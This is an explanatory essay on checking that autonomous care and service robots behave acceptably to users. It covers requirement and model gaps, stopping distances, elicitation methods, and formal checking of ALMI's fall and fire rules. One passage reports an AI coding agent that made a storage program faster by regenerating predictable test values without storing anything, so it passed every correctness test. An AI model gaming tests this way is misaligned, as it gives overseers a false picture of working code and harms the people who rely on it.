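# Checking that autonomous robots behave acceptably to their users: user validation and test scenarios

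## Why meeting the specification is not enough

User validation of an autonomous robot means having people use or meet the robot, recording what happens and asking how they judge it. It is one part of finding out whether a robot that works among people behaves in a way they can accept. Such robots fetch things in private homes, take orders in restaurants, move goods along corridors or share a bench with factory workers, and they choose many of their own movements. Engineers have good methods for checking a machine against its specification, but these methods miss many problems when the specification is wrong or when people and places differ from what its writers assumed.

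The ALMI research project programmed a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm, to help a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to define its two tasks, which were helping to cook a pasta dish and calling for help after a fall or a fire. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample rule for falls. When the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call in that time. The exception is meant to respect an adult's right to refuse an ambulance, but it treats lack of assent as refusal. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the call for the person who most needs it.

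This is a worked example, so nobody was harmed. A formal analysis exposes the flaw on paper, and a better-worded exception repairs it. But an ordinary test would have missed the flaw, because a tester who laid a dummy on the floor, waited four minutes and heard no call would look up the rule, find the exception and record a pass.

Checking a design against the same rule can reveal a different mistake. Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design in which the robot finishes fetching ingredients before it attends to the fall. The person assents to the call, but the robot makes it only after more than four minutes. Given a model of that design and the rule, an automated checker finds the violation and prints the sequence of events that leads to it. The checker finds no such violation when the person is unconscious, because the rule then requires the robot not to call.

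### Checking the robot and checking the description

A *requirement* states what should be true in the world when the robot is in use, for instance that people who collapse get help. A *specification* states what the robot itself must do, in terms of what it can sense and control, for instance that it must send a call within a set number of minutes when the camera image shows a person on the floor. *Verification* is checking that a system meets its specification. *Validation* is checking that it does what the people concerned need in the setting where they use it.

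Many engineers use "requirement" for both kinds of statement. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, lists requirements for an imaginary restaurant robot, including that it shall not crash into people and that it shall not exceed 0.8 metres per second. The speed limit is a specification in the sense used here, since a robot can measure and limit its own speed. Whether a collision happens depends partly on other people, such as a waiter coming round the corner, so a robot can keep to the speed limit and still hit someone.

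Easterbrook (2004), in the draft textbook chapter *What are requirements?*, divides verification and validation into two checks each. To verify a program, developers check whether it satisfies its specification, and whether the specification satisfies the requirements if the stated facts about the world hold. To validate it, they check whether they have found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts. Easterbrook regards verification as objective if the wording is precise enough, and validation as always subjective. The claim about validation seems a little too strong for the facts. Developers can measure how fast people walk, for example, although they have to judge which people to measure, and two developers may well choose differently.

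Tests come from *scenarios*, which describe a setting, the people and robot in it, and how events unfold. Chur and colleagues divide a test case into the state beforehand, the input, the expected outcome and the state afterwards. The *test oracle* is the program, measurement or person that compares the expected outcome with what happened and decides whether the run passed. An oracle that applies the ALMI rule passes the silent robot, even though a nurse watching the same run would not.

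Software engineers call the stage at which the nurse should be involved acceptance testing. Chur and colleagues distinguish acceptance tests, which check that developers built the right system, from end-to-end tests, which check that they built the system correctly. But in their account, an acceptance test compares the robot with its "predefined requirements", and users or customers confirm the result. If the fall rule is one of those requirements, the robot passes unless a user or customer objects. Researchers also pay little attention to this stage. The review counts six papers on acceptance testing of robots, compared with 43 on testing in simulation.

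### What has to be true of the world

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, set out how a specification and a requirement connect. Three things are involved:

E, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, S is the specification, and E is the set of environment properties that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so if everything on its left is true, R must be true. A specification usually entails very little about the world without E.

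Jackson and Zave give the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants entries never to exceed payments. The computer controlling the turnstile can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and can send signals to lock and unlock it, but it cannot detect entries. Jackson and Zave accept a statement as a specification only if it mentions only events that the computer shares with its surroundings, constrains only what the computer controls, and does not depend on the future. The customer's requirement fails the first condition because it mentions entries.

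Turning the customer's wish that nobody enters the zoo without paying into a specification a programmer can use requires studying the turnstile. Visitors must push the barrier before they can enter, and they cannot push it when it is locked. Hydraulic damping leaves at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more pass before the next push. The computer therefore has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier after the push that uses up the last coin. This limit comes from the damper, not the software. If the damper wears out and the next visitor can push after 500 milliseconds, a program that locks the barrier after 700 still meets its specification, but a visitor can enter without paying.

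For a robot that should stop before it touches a person, the requirement is that no moving part touches anyone. The specification might be that when a sensor detects a person at a set distance, the robot comes to rest within a set time. To derive this specification from the requirement, the developers have to assume how fast people approach.

The usual calculation comes from a standard for placing protective devices around machines, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization). In outline, the distance must be at least the person's approach speed multiplied by the system's total response time, plus allowances such as how far a hand can get past the sensor before it reacts. For walking, the standard sets the speed at 1.6 metres per second, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. The robot in *Safe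 physical HRI* (2019) took 0.1 seconds to react to a stop signal and 0.43 seconds to stop moving, so the person's share of the distance was:

1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.43 s) ≈ 0.85 m

If we ignore the robot's own travel and the sensor's errors, which the full formula adds, a sensor that triggers at 0.85 metres stops the robot before most people reach it. *Proximal‐dominant knee–ankle coordination compensations in football players with chronic ankle instability* cites Bohannon and colleagues' norms for healthy adults, which put normal walking at 1.27 to 1.46 metres per second and the fastest walking at 2.53. At the fastest pace, a person would cover 1.34 metres in the time the robot takes to react and brake, so they reach it after about a third of a second, with almost 0.2 seconds of braking still to go. The robot met its specification for detection distance and stopping time, but it was still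 moving when the person walked into it because one statement in E was false.

The standard explicitly excludes running, jumping and falling, covers only people aged 14 and over, and states that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower than its values. It also describes those values as proven in practice, which is a reasonable justification in a factory. But in the home of someone who falls and whose grandchildren visit, the exclusions cover much of ordinary life.

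Designers also substitute their own speeds for the standard's. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second, half the standard's figure, because of the size of the workspace. That may be reasonable in a cramped cell, but it also halves the part of the distance that allows for the person's movement, and testing the robot's brakes would not show whether people approach faster than assumed.

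The calculation is even harder for a walking robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that the robot's speed adds to the person's, and that its stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride. The paper therefore gives a worst-case bound, which it does not call a certified distance.

These robot collisions are only calculated, but Easterbrook cites a real accident of the same form. An aircraft should engage reverse thrust only when it is moving on the runway. The software cannot sense this directly, so it relies on pulses from wheel sensors and on the assumption that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is rolling along the ground. In Warsaw in 1993, a Lufthansa aircraft touched down very lightly on a wet runway. The flight computer did not detect the landing, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and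 the aircraft overran the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Several things went wrong that day, and Easterbrook counts the failure to detect the landing as a major one.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) name two ways such checks diverge from reality. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and the recorded requirements. It can arise because the record omits something, two readers understand it differently, two entries conflict, or people's wishes have changed. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and the real world. Their subject is software in general, especially code written by AI agents, and they did not study robots.

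In one example, an AI agent had to speed up a program that stores values and returns them on request. It made the program about six times faster, and the program passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The test values were predictable, so the program could regenerate each one when asked. Nobody had written down that a store must keep what its clients put in, which is a requirement gap. Real clients do not supply predictable values, which is a model gap. Adding the missing requirement or using less predictable test data would have closed only one of these gaps. A mathematical proof that the program meets its recorded requirements under the assumed conditions would have closed neither.

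The hurrying walker is clearly a model gap. The unconscious person is mainly a requirement gap, since hardly anyone would want what the rule requires. It could also be a false assumption about the world, that anyone who has not consented has refused. Which label fits depends on what the developers wrote down, and determines whether they should change the rule or the assumption behind it.

The stopping robot's requirement covers only contact, but people may object well before the robot touches them. *CALM* (2026) compared different arm positions of the same humanoid robot under otherwise controlled approaches and found that arm position affected when people intervened, so distance alone did not explain when they stopped the robot. The paper notes that safety standards deal with physical hazards and do not define when a physically permitted approach becomes unacceptable to the person in front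 of the robot. *Acceptable behaviour* is therefore behaviour that is safe and that the people affected judge tolerable. A robot can halt at a correctly calculated distance and still frighten someone, and a user may be pleased by a robot that moves faster than is safe.

Both gaps are wider for robots than for a program that stores values, partly because people differ. Easterbrook imagines a password system that works in an office but fails in a care home, where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. Calinescu and colleagues add that an individual user's preferences may stay unknown until the robot is in use. A single rule about calling an ambulance, or a single walking speed, will therefore be wrong for some users.

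Users may also change their behavior after a system is released, as Krentsel and colleagues observe. A worker who has learned that a robot arm always stops has less reason to slow down when walking past it, so approach speeds measured in the first week could underestimate those in the tenth. Applying this observation about software to robots is an inference, and only measurement over time would show how large the effect is.

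Users also change their minds, often because of the robot. Easterbrook writes that users who are shown an early prototype will usually think of new things it should do. Someone who agreed that the robot should ring a daughter after every fall may no longer want this after the second false alarm. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that developers can narrow the two gaps but generally cannot certify that they are closed in an open and changing world.

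Developers take many steps between learning what users need and judging whether a robot behaves acceptably, and each step can lose something that mattered to the user. They first find out what people need and turn it into written rules. They then work out what harm the robot could do, derive scenarios from it, describe those scenarios precisely and choose which ones to run. Simulated people let them run thousands of tests with little effort, but someone still has to decide which of the resulting behaviour was acceptable. Next, developers run trials with real people, which they can combine with simulation and mathematical proof, as one team did for a robot that hands over objects. Official rules govern what a maker must show before release. After release, developers use evidence from the field to revise the rules they wrote at the start.

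## Finding out what users need

Software engineers call finding out what a system should do *requirements elicitation*. Palomares, Franch and colleagues (2021) interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish IT companies for *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation*. Most relied on meetings and workshops, and they had trouble understanding what people needed and prioritizing those needs. Palomares and colleagues point out that elicitation takes more than writing down what users say. It is harder for robots because few of the people developers consult have ever used one.

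### Asking and watching

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, used interviews and focus groups to plan a robot for a nursing home. The robot would find residents, remind them of therapy appointments and walk them to the therapy room. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. For each task, interviewers first asked open questions about what matters when staff do it and what would matter if a robot did it. They then presented 14 cards, each with the name and definition of a value such as privacy or calmness. The interviewee picked the three most important values for that task and explained the choice.

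Open questions let people raise things the researchers had not thought of, and eight of the 22 values on the final list were not on the cards. The cards remind people of values they might not raise themselves. Someone who never thought to mention privacy may still pick that card and have a lot to say about it. Interviews also show why users need something. One therapist explained that residents often stop on the way and say they feel dizzy, so they must be able to lean on the robot. A developer who thought of the robot only as a guide could easily have built one that tips over when someone leans on it.

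In a focus group, participants respond to one another as well as to the researcher. Zhong and Schmiedel held one with three residents, who watched a real robot demonstrate possible interactions and discussed them. A member of the care staff sat in, which may have helped the residents take part but may also have discouraged them from criticising their care.

Interviews work less well for difficulties that people have stopped noticing. *Participatory Design for Assistive Mobility in Indian Homes, Grounded in Lived Experience* (Rautela, Swain and Vasudevan, 2026) reports interviews with six people with lower-limb impairments, who talked mainly about getting around outside and said they had adapted to moving around at home. Yet four of the six needed help indoors, particularly with using the bathroom and moving between bed and wheelchair. One woman used her wheelchair only for hospital visits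 and moved around the house on her hands and body. Rautela and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to present a difficulty as a problem to be solved when they regard it as a normal part of home life. The setting may also have affected the answers, since the interviews took place at a disability camp in a government hospital, where people could well have been thinking about official equipment.

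Developers can observe what people do instead of relying on them to describe their own habits. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Activities of Daily Living*, Petrich, Jin and colleagues (2021) counted how often people do everyday tasks to find out which ones a wheelchair-mounted robot arm should help with. They used two sets of existing recordings. In one, three people wore cameras that took two pictures a minute, for 79 days in total. In the other, sensors built into household objects recorded when someone used them. Opening and closing doors, counting cupboards and drawers, was the most frequent task, at 94 times a day. Eating and drinking occurred 8.8 times a day in the camera data and 4.4 in the sensor data.

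The cameras missed quick door openings, and the sensors mostly missed mobile phones. Counting how often people do a task also doesn't show how much it matters to them. A person might open drawers all day without minding the effort and care far more about being able to drink without help. Counts also leave out activities people have given up. One woman in the Indian study wanted to bake but rarely entered the kitchen because her family thought it too demanding for her, so a camera in her house would have recorded no baking.

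### Robot task analysis

*Applied cognitive task analysis* uses three interviews to find out what an expert thinks about while working. In the first, the expert divides the task into three to six steps and marks those that demand the most thought. In the second, the interviewer asks how the expert makes decisions during the task. In the third, the expert talks through a difficult case, which can bring out knowledge that the earlier questions missed. Leahy and Siu (2024) adapt these interviews for robots in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* and call the result *robot task analysis*.

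A robot's developer has to work out details that a new carer would not need explained, such as how to see a cup and grip it. Robot task analysis therefore also covers the task's physical and sensory demands, and what must be true before and after each step. Leahy and Siu also recommend following experts at work, because people describe less of what they do as it becomes automatic.

The third interview could have exposed the flaw in the ALMI fall rule, but only if the interviewer had chosen a fall in which the person does not answer. A nurse talking through that case would probably have said that silence is a reason to call an ambulance.

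Leahy and Siu also list expectations that people have of each other but rarely state. People expect others to move efficiently towards their goals, adjust when conditions change, respond to social cues and look at what they are about to use. They take unusually fast movement as a sign of urgency. They also expect smooth movement, which engineers can express as keeping the squared *jerk* low, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Leahy and Siu found many of these expectations in research on infants, who react when a person or object behaves unexpectedly. They note that several may not apply to autistic people or people with certain brain injuries, which matters for a care robot.

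Developers then draw up a matrix with the expectations along one side and the parts of the robot along the other, and consider how each pair interacts. For example, the robot's controller may already keep movements smooth, but the matrix prompts developers to check the motion planner too, because one common type of planner produces jagged paths. If developers decide to leave an expectation unmet, they should tell users why. A robot that searches the most likely places first may seem to wander, and its users will trust it more easily if they know what it is doing.

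Leahy and Siu argue for robot task analysis on theoretical grounds and leave practical validation to future work. Their worked example, part of a self-driving car, leads to design concerns that engineers already knew about, and they do not claim these are new. It is therefore not yet known whether the method uncovers needs that ordinary interviews miss. The method also relies on experts in the task, who may not be the people the robot serves. For a feeding robot, a carer can explain how to hold the fork, but only the person being fed can describe how it feels when the fork arrives too soon.

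### Imagining robots with the people who might use them

In co-design workshops, future users help decide what a robot should be like. Many projects hold them only after choosing a robot, so participants can do little more than comment on it. Higgins, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty*, began without a chosen robot. They held seven workshops around the UK in 2022 with older people, carers and healthcare professionals. They recorded 61 participants, counting some people twice because they attended two sessions.

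The first workshops used personas, fictional people with described lives and difficulties, to get participants talking about life with frailty. The researchers picked out six recurring difficulties and devised a robot for each, without considering whether it could be built. One would suggest activities to people in low spirits, and another would offer an arm on the stairs. About two weeks later, participants looked at illustrated descriptions of the robots and discussed what they liked and disliked and what else they wanted to know.

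Participants raised concerns that a laboratory test would be unlikely to reveal, such as the cost of electricity and the lack of space in the smaller homes many had moved to. They wanted robots to be unobtrusive, but also easy to see so that nobody would trip over them. These wishes conflict, so a developer who recorded only one could build a robot that passes its tests but annoys or injures its owner.

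For *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six people who need help with eating to imagine a restaurant meal with a robot. Each described the scenes aloud, and an AI image generator drew them as a storyboard. The researchers then asked what the robot was doing at nine moments in the meal, and why. Participants wanted the robot to do much more than feed them. They imagined it raising their glass for a toast, serving them from a shared dish and finding the gluten-free items on the menu. One wanted red, yellow and green lights to show what the robot was about to do.

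Kashyap and colleagues compare these answers with an earlier study in which Nanavati and colleagues showed people videos of robots feeding someone with other people present. Participants in that study talked more about how the robot should feed them without drawing attention. Inventing the scenes themselves may have helped Kashyap's participants think more broadly. But six people is a very small sample, and the two groups of researchers asked different questions. An image generator can add things that nobody asked for, so Kashyap and colleagues analysed what people said and ignored the pictures.

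Participants in India found it harder to imagine future devices. After the interviews, Rautela and colleagues gave 16 people at a spinal injuries centre a booklet with pictures to annotate. Ten responded actively to photographs of shelves, steps, kitchens and bathrooms, using stickers or sketches to mark the heights they preferred. Only two responded to the pages on imagined future devices, mostly with doubts about cost, complexity and whether the devices would work. Some of the difference may be because they did most of the work with the booklet alone and partly in writing, whereas Kashyap's participants had a researcher beside them to ask follow-up questions. The doubts were still useful, because a device has to fit users' homes and budgets to meet their needs.

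Video lets researchers reach many more people, but viewers can judge only what the film-makers chose to include. *Astro, I'm Home!* (Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to make the film fairer. The researchers kept Astro, a robot that moves around a home and monitors it, in a home for two months, worked through its tasks to find out what made it hard to use, and then included those problems in the film. Video can also help developers choose a robot's settings. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), ten adults with severe physical impairments used videos to express preferences about a robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. The researchers left out feeding and handing over objects, where contact matters most and video is probably least informative.

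### Testing an ability before building it

In a *Wizard of Oz* study, people use a robot that seems to act by itself while a hidden person operates it. Developers can then see how people react to an ability before spending months building it.

*Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a robot arm that people would control by looking at objects. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and sat in front of a table. An experimenter at a computer two metres behind them saw on a screen which object they were looking at and started a programmed movement. When a participant looked at a bottle, for example, the robot poured a drink. The robot began to move one to five seconds after the participant chose an object.

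The study gave the developers measurements as well as opinions. If the robot had required people to look at an object for half a second, about 70 per cent of their choices would have worked. Only 38 per cent of looks at food on the table lasted that long, partly because the glasses tracked downward looks less accurately. Requiring a shorter look would catch more choices, but the robot would also act on more glances that people did not intend as commands.

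However, the hidden operator made the robot look more capable than an autonomous one would be. The experimenter knew the order of each participant's tasks in advance, every object had a fixed place, and the robot's movements were programmed beforehand. People who liked this robot might not like one that sometimes picked up the wrong cup.

The 24 people who used the robot had no motor disabilities. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues also showed a video of it in an online survey, which 34 people completed at least in part: 14 with severe motor disabilities, nine relatives or friends and 11 medical professionals. Seventeen thought that they, or the person they cared for, could use the system, three thought they could not and 14 did not answer. Nobody in the survey raised safety, but some of those who used the robot did. One feared setting off the wrong action by looking at the wrong object, and another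 criticised the position of the emergency stop. Two felt calmer once they knew that the arm would not reach past the table.

Using the robot may well have brought out these worries, but the study cannot show this because the two groups also differed in other ways. All the people with severe motor disabilities were in the group that only watched a video. The researchers also acknowledge that they never asked the survey respondents whether they would feel safe.

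### Where people want different things

The survey shows how much the answers depend on who is asked and how. People with disabilities most often wanted help with eating and drinking, and they also mentioned scratching, putting on make-up and picking things up from the floor. Before the video, relatives and professionals named tasks such as making beds, laundry, documentation and correspondence with doctors. But the survey asked professionals which tasks they would most like to hand over to make care easier, so they listed their own chores.

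Relatives and professionals mentioned eating once before the video and five times after it, when the question was about this particular robot. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues argue that the variety of answers shows the tasks in the video did not influence people. This seems doubtful because the video showed the robot handling food, although the change in the question could also explain the increase.

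In the nursing home, everyone agreed that residents should have the final say about going to therapy. Caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders wanted the robot to encourage a reluctant resident before it accepted a refusal, but the residents did not ask for this and associated respect with letting them decide. Two relatives thought the robot needed some polite authority, or residents might not follow it.

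Residents and a caregiver also disagreed about whether residents should return from therapy alone. One resident wanted to do so to avoid telling the robot where to go, and another to avoid burdening it. The caregiver objected that some residents cannot judge the danger and that staff might be unable to find them afterwards. A robot that always accompanies residents would satisfy the caregiver but go against both residents' wishes. A developer who recorded only "residents must return safely" would therefore have favored the caregiver without noticing the disagreement.

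Users also disagree with each other. In the same home, one resident was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to wait for permission. Some of Kashyap's participants wanted a dining robot to have a name and greet their friends, while others wanted it to stay in the background. *Control Without Control* (2026) reports that two people preferred the same adaptive robot, one because "it was much faster" and the other because "it moved slower, like I wanted", so an average speed would probably have pleased neither.

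Caregivers in different countries can approve of a robot equally but differ in whether they expect to use it. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed videos of four care robots to 298 people with healthcare experience, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile, but did not ask patients. For a robot that delivers supplies, the Mexican and Chilean group reported a more favourable attitude on a seven-point scale (5.9 against 5.4) but a weaker intention to use it (3.7 against 4.9). The intention questions asked whether participants would use the robot in the next 12 or 24 months, so a nurse who liked the robot would still have to answer no if her hospital could not afford one. In discussing fairness, participants in Mexico and Chile talked mostly about who could afford the robots, while those in the United States talked more about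 biased algorithms.

Engineers' priorities can differ from those of users. A review by Nanavati and colleagues (cited by Fischer-Janzen and colleagues) found that most researchers work on mobility and eating, while people who need assistance ask for help with going out, managing money, housework, preparing meals, bathing and dressing. Some of these tasks are poorly suited to a robot arm, but the mismatch is still large.

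Researchers may also put a study's requirements ahead of users' wishes. In *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026) showed 15 students with anxiety and 15 therapists a tabletop robot that guides therapy exercises. The researchers reduced the swivelling that participants found distracting and let users adjust how expressively the robot moved. Some participants also wanted to use the accompanying website on their phones, but the researchers did not allow this because the study needed continuous webcam recordings, which phones could not reliably make.

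### Whether users know what they need

Users can leave out a need, or state one that later proves wrong, for several reasons, not only because they do not know what they need. Developers should respond differently to each reason.

Some needs are *tacit*: people act on them without putting them into words. The Indian interviewees knew how they got to the bathroom, but did not think of it as something a designer could change. Asking people to show such needs can help. Two of the interviewees agreed to photograph difficult places at home and sent 11 pictures over the next ten days.

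Other needs are embarrassing to state. One of the robots in the British workshops helped people to use the toilet. None of the participants wanted to use it, but most agreed that it could be useful for people with greater health needs. They also thought that it could spare both carers and the people they help some discomfort. Some participants may have been too embarrassed to admit that they would want the robot. Others may have been right that they did not need it yet, or may have preferred a human carer. Private interviews might distinguish embarrassment from real refusal better than a group discussion. Until such interviews are held, developers should not count "useful for others" as a wish to use the robot.

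People may also form wishes without any experience of a robot. Petrich and colleagues cite a survey of 67 people before and after they received a robot arm. Beforehand, users favoured picking up dropped objects and leisure activities, while caregivers favoured essentials such as taking medication. After using the arm, users gave more weight to work-related tasks. This survey, which Petrich and colleagues report only briefly, is the closest evidence here to a direct test of wishes against later judgement. It does not show that the earlier answers were mistaken, because someone who cannot work without a robot arm has little reason to ask for help at work, and may start to want it once working seems possible.

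Taking part in design can also change people's views. *ESSbots* (2026) describes a series of workshops where teenagers helped design small social robots. Four of the seven participants questioned at one workshop felt that their perception of the robots had changed over the series. Such participants are better informed, but also less like someone meeting the robot for the first time. Newcomers to a later workshop thought the design might have gone in a different and perhaps better direction if they had joined earlier.

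Finally, some needs go unreported because nobody asked about them. The lack of safety concerns in the eye-tracking survey is weak evidence about whether people with disabilities worry about a robot holding a fork near their face, because the researchers did not ask them. This supports the reply that the fault often lies with the questions, or with the choice of people to answer them. But better questions would not have let the robot-arm users predict how their priorities would change, so developers also need to ask again after people have used the robot. In the nursing home, the choice of people mattered most. If Zhong and Schmiedel had interviewed only staff and relatives, they would have heard broad support for a robot that urges reluctant residents to go to therapy, but they would not have heard from those residents.

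## Turning needs into written rules, and what is lost

A nursing-home resident may tell developers that she wants to decide for herself whether to go to therapy, but someone still has to write down what the robot should do when she hesitates or changes her mind. Calinescu and colleagues describe a process that produces *SLEEC rules*, machine-readable rules that record social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms. Their example is ALMI, the home robot whose rule about falls makes it abandon an unconscious person. Tracing that rule through the process shows how a reasonable need can become a badly written rule.

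### From a principle to a rule

In this case, people need to be able to refuse help. The developers begin by listing what the robot can perceive and do. An *event* happens at a particular moment, such as detecting a person on the floor or calling emergency support. A *measure* is a value the robot can look up when needed, such as whether the user is busy.

Ethicists, lawyers, users and others then choose the principles that matter for this robot, one of which is respect for human autonomy. A robot cannot detect autonomy, so they look for a *proxy*, something more concrete that can stand in for it. For ALMI the proxy is the person's assent, which the robot checks through voice recognition. They then combine events and measures into rules of the form "when this happens, then do that", with optional deadlines and with exceptions that begin with "unless". The smoke alarm rule, for example, reads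 "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". In ordinary English, the three sample rules are:

- **R1:** At mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes. If the user is busy, remind them later instead.
- **R2:** When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **R3:** When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes. If the person does not assent, make no such call for 4 minutes.

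The need has already changed by the time it becomes R3. The ban covers people who refuse or are unconscious, but also people who mumble or do not understand the question.

### A fall and a fire

Calinescu and colleagues check the rules before anyone builds them into a robot. Their software translates the rules into mathematical form and searches for situations in which the robot cannot obey them all. It finds one involving R2 and R3.

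Suppose a person falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call, so R3 forbids calling until minute 4. At minute 1 the smoke alarm goes off, and R2 requires a call by minute 3. Whatever the robot does, it breaks a rule. More generally, if the alarm sounds *a* minutes after the fall, R2 requires a call by minute *a* + 2, and the ban makes this impossible when:

a + 2 ≤ 4, which means a ≤ 2

So the robot cannot obey both rules if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can obey both by waiting for the ban to end and calling between minutes 4 and 5, although few people would want it to delay the call during a kitchen fire.

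This calculation uses the four-minute ban in Calinescu and colleagues' table of rules, but their discussion gives the ban as three minutes. They also write that the rules conflict if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, but that window is too long whether the ban lasts three minutes or four.

Their repair shortens the ban to one minute. This works if the fall comes before the alarm, because R2 then never requires a call before minute 2. But people may fall while hurrying away from a fire. If someone falls 90 seconds after the alarm and the robot has not yet called, R2 requires a call within 30 seconds, but the new ban lasts 60. The table counts minutes from the fall and assumes that the person is conscious and refuses.

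| Smoke alarm sounds | R2 requires a call by | With a 4-minute ban | With a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute after the fall | minute 3 | impossible | possible after minute 1 |
| 3 minutes after the fall | minute 5 | possible after minute 4 | possible at once |
| 1.5 minutes before the fall, no call yet | minute 0.5 | impossible | impossible |

A robot that always called within a minute of the alarm would avoid the problem in the last row, but R2 allows two minutes.

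### A person who cannot answer

R3's treatment of unconscious people is a different kind of fault, which a search for conflicts would not reveal because it involves no contradiction. Calinescu and colleagues find it by comparing the rules with one of the system's purposes, getting help for an unresponsive person on the floor. The software can make this comparison only if someone has thought of that situation and written the purpose down.

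The repair adds a new measure, whether the user is responsive. The robot could ask "Are you okay?" and check for a reaction. With the shorter ban included, the new rule is:

- **R3′:** When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes. If the person is responsive and does not assent, make no such call for 1 minute.

An unconscious person now gets an ambulance. But if a conscious person refuses one, R3′ requires nothing after the first minute, so the robot obeys the rule whether it then calls against the person's wishes or never calls. If the person passes out at minute 2, the robot is required to call only if it registers a new fall, and the rule does not specify whether it should register one for someone already on the floor.

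The original rule had the same problem after four minutes. Shortening the time for which a refusal counts from four minutes to one was a way to resolve a conflict with the smoke alarm rule, not a response to anything users had said about refusing help. A better repair might have lifted the ban only during a fire, and let users decide how long the robot should respect a refusal and how often it should ask again.

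### From the rule to the robot

Programmers then have to build the rules into the robot, partly as checks that block forbidden actions while it runs. Calinescu and colleagues describe the check for R3′ as preventing a call unless the person assents, except when something more urgent applies, such as a smoke alarm. This description omits responsiveness, so a programmer who worked from it would reintroduce the flaw that R3′ fixed. It also gives the smoke alarm priority, which would resolve the conflict in the last row of the table, but the written rules don't include that priority. This is probably loose wording in a summary, but a real project produces many summaries, and a programmer may well read one instead of the rule.

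Finally, engineers check a model of the robot's design against the rules. They draw the model in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot controllers, and use *model checking*, which computes exhaustively whether a mathematical model satisfies a stated property. For the design that puts fetching ingredients before the fall, the checker prints the following sequence, in which each tick of the clock is a minute:

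1. The robot tells the user that it is mealtime and, one tick later, starts to fetch ingredients.
2. A person falls.
3. Three ticks later, the robot abandons the ingredients.
4. Two ticks after that, it has the person's assent and calls for help.

The call comes five minutes after the fall, one minute too late. The robot would have met the deadline if it had abandoned the ingredients a minute sooner and the later steps had taken the same time. Engineers can see from this which part of the design to change. Once a model passes, other tools can turn it into code. In the model, however, a fall is an event that simply occurs, while a real robot may have to recognise someone lying behind a sofa.

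### Four faults that software can find

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define the faults more exactly. Rules *conflict* if the robot can get into a situation where it cannot obey them all. A rule is *redundant* if removing it would allow no new behaviour. For example, a rule that a robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request is redundant if other rules require it to send a signal as soon as it gets the request and to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal.

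To look for over-restriction and insufficiency, the software needs more than the rules. Let B be the set of all behaviours that the rules allow. People also write down purposes, which the robot must be able to achieve, and concerns, which are things it should not do. If P is the set of behaviours that achieve a purpose, the rules are *over-restrictive* when no behaviour belongs to both sets:

B ∩ P = ∅

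In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call, so it must leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If its purpose includes staying with the user for 30 minutes, it cannot do so without breaking a rule.

If C is the set of behaviours that realise a concern, the rules are *insufficient* when they allow at least one of them:

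B ∩ C ≠ ∅

R3′ allows the robot to call an ambulance after one minute, even if the person keeps refusing. It is therefore insufficient in this sense if people record that possibility as a concern.

To find out how common these faults are, Feng and colleagues examined rules for nine systems, including ALMI, a robot that helps people to dress, a factory robot arm and a drone that looks for tree diseases. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small teams and reviewed them by hand. The software then checked each system's rules in less than a minute. It found no rule that always led to a conflict, probably because the reviewers had already removed such rules. But it found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, eight redundancies, two cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency, excluding six that the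 teams rejected as false alarms. These figures add up to 68, but the abstract gives a total of 62 and the paper's count of repairs covers 63, so the exact number is unclear.

All nine sets of rules were insufficient in at least one way. Omissions survived the review better than contradictions, probably because a reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing two written rules but has nothing to compare with a missing one. Sixty per cent of the repairs added a rule. The teams also added 15 events or measures, so some repairs needed more than better wording.

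The people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, but they worked separately from the software developers. None of them took part as a future user of the robots, so the study cannot show how many needs a user would find missing from the rules.

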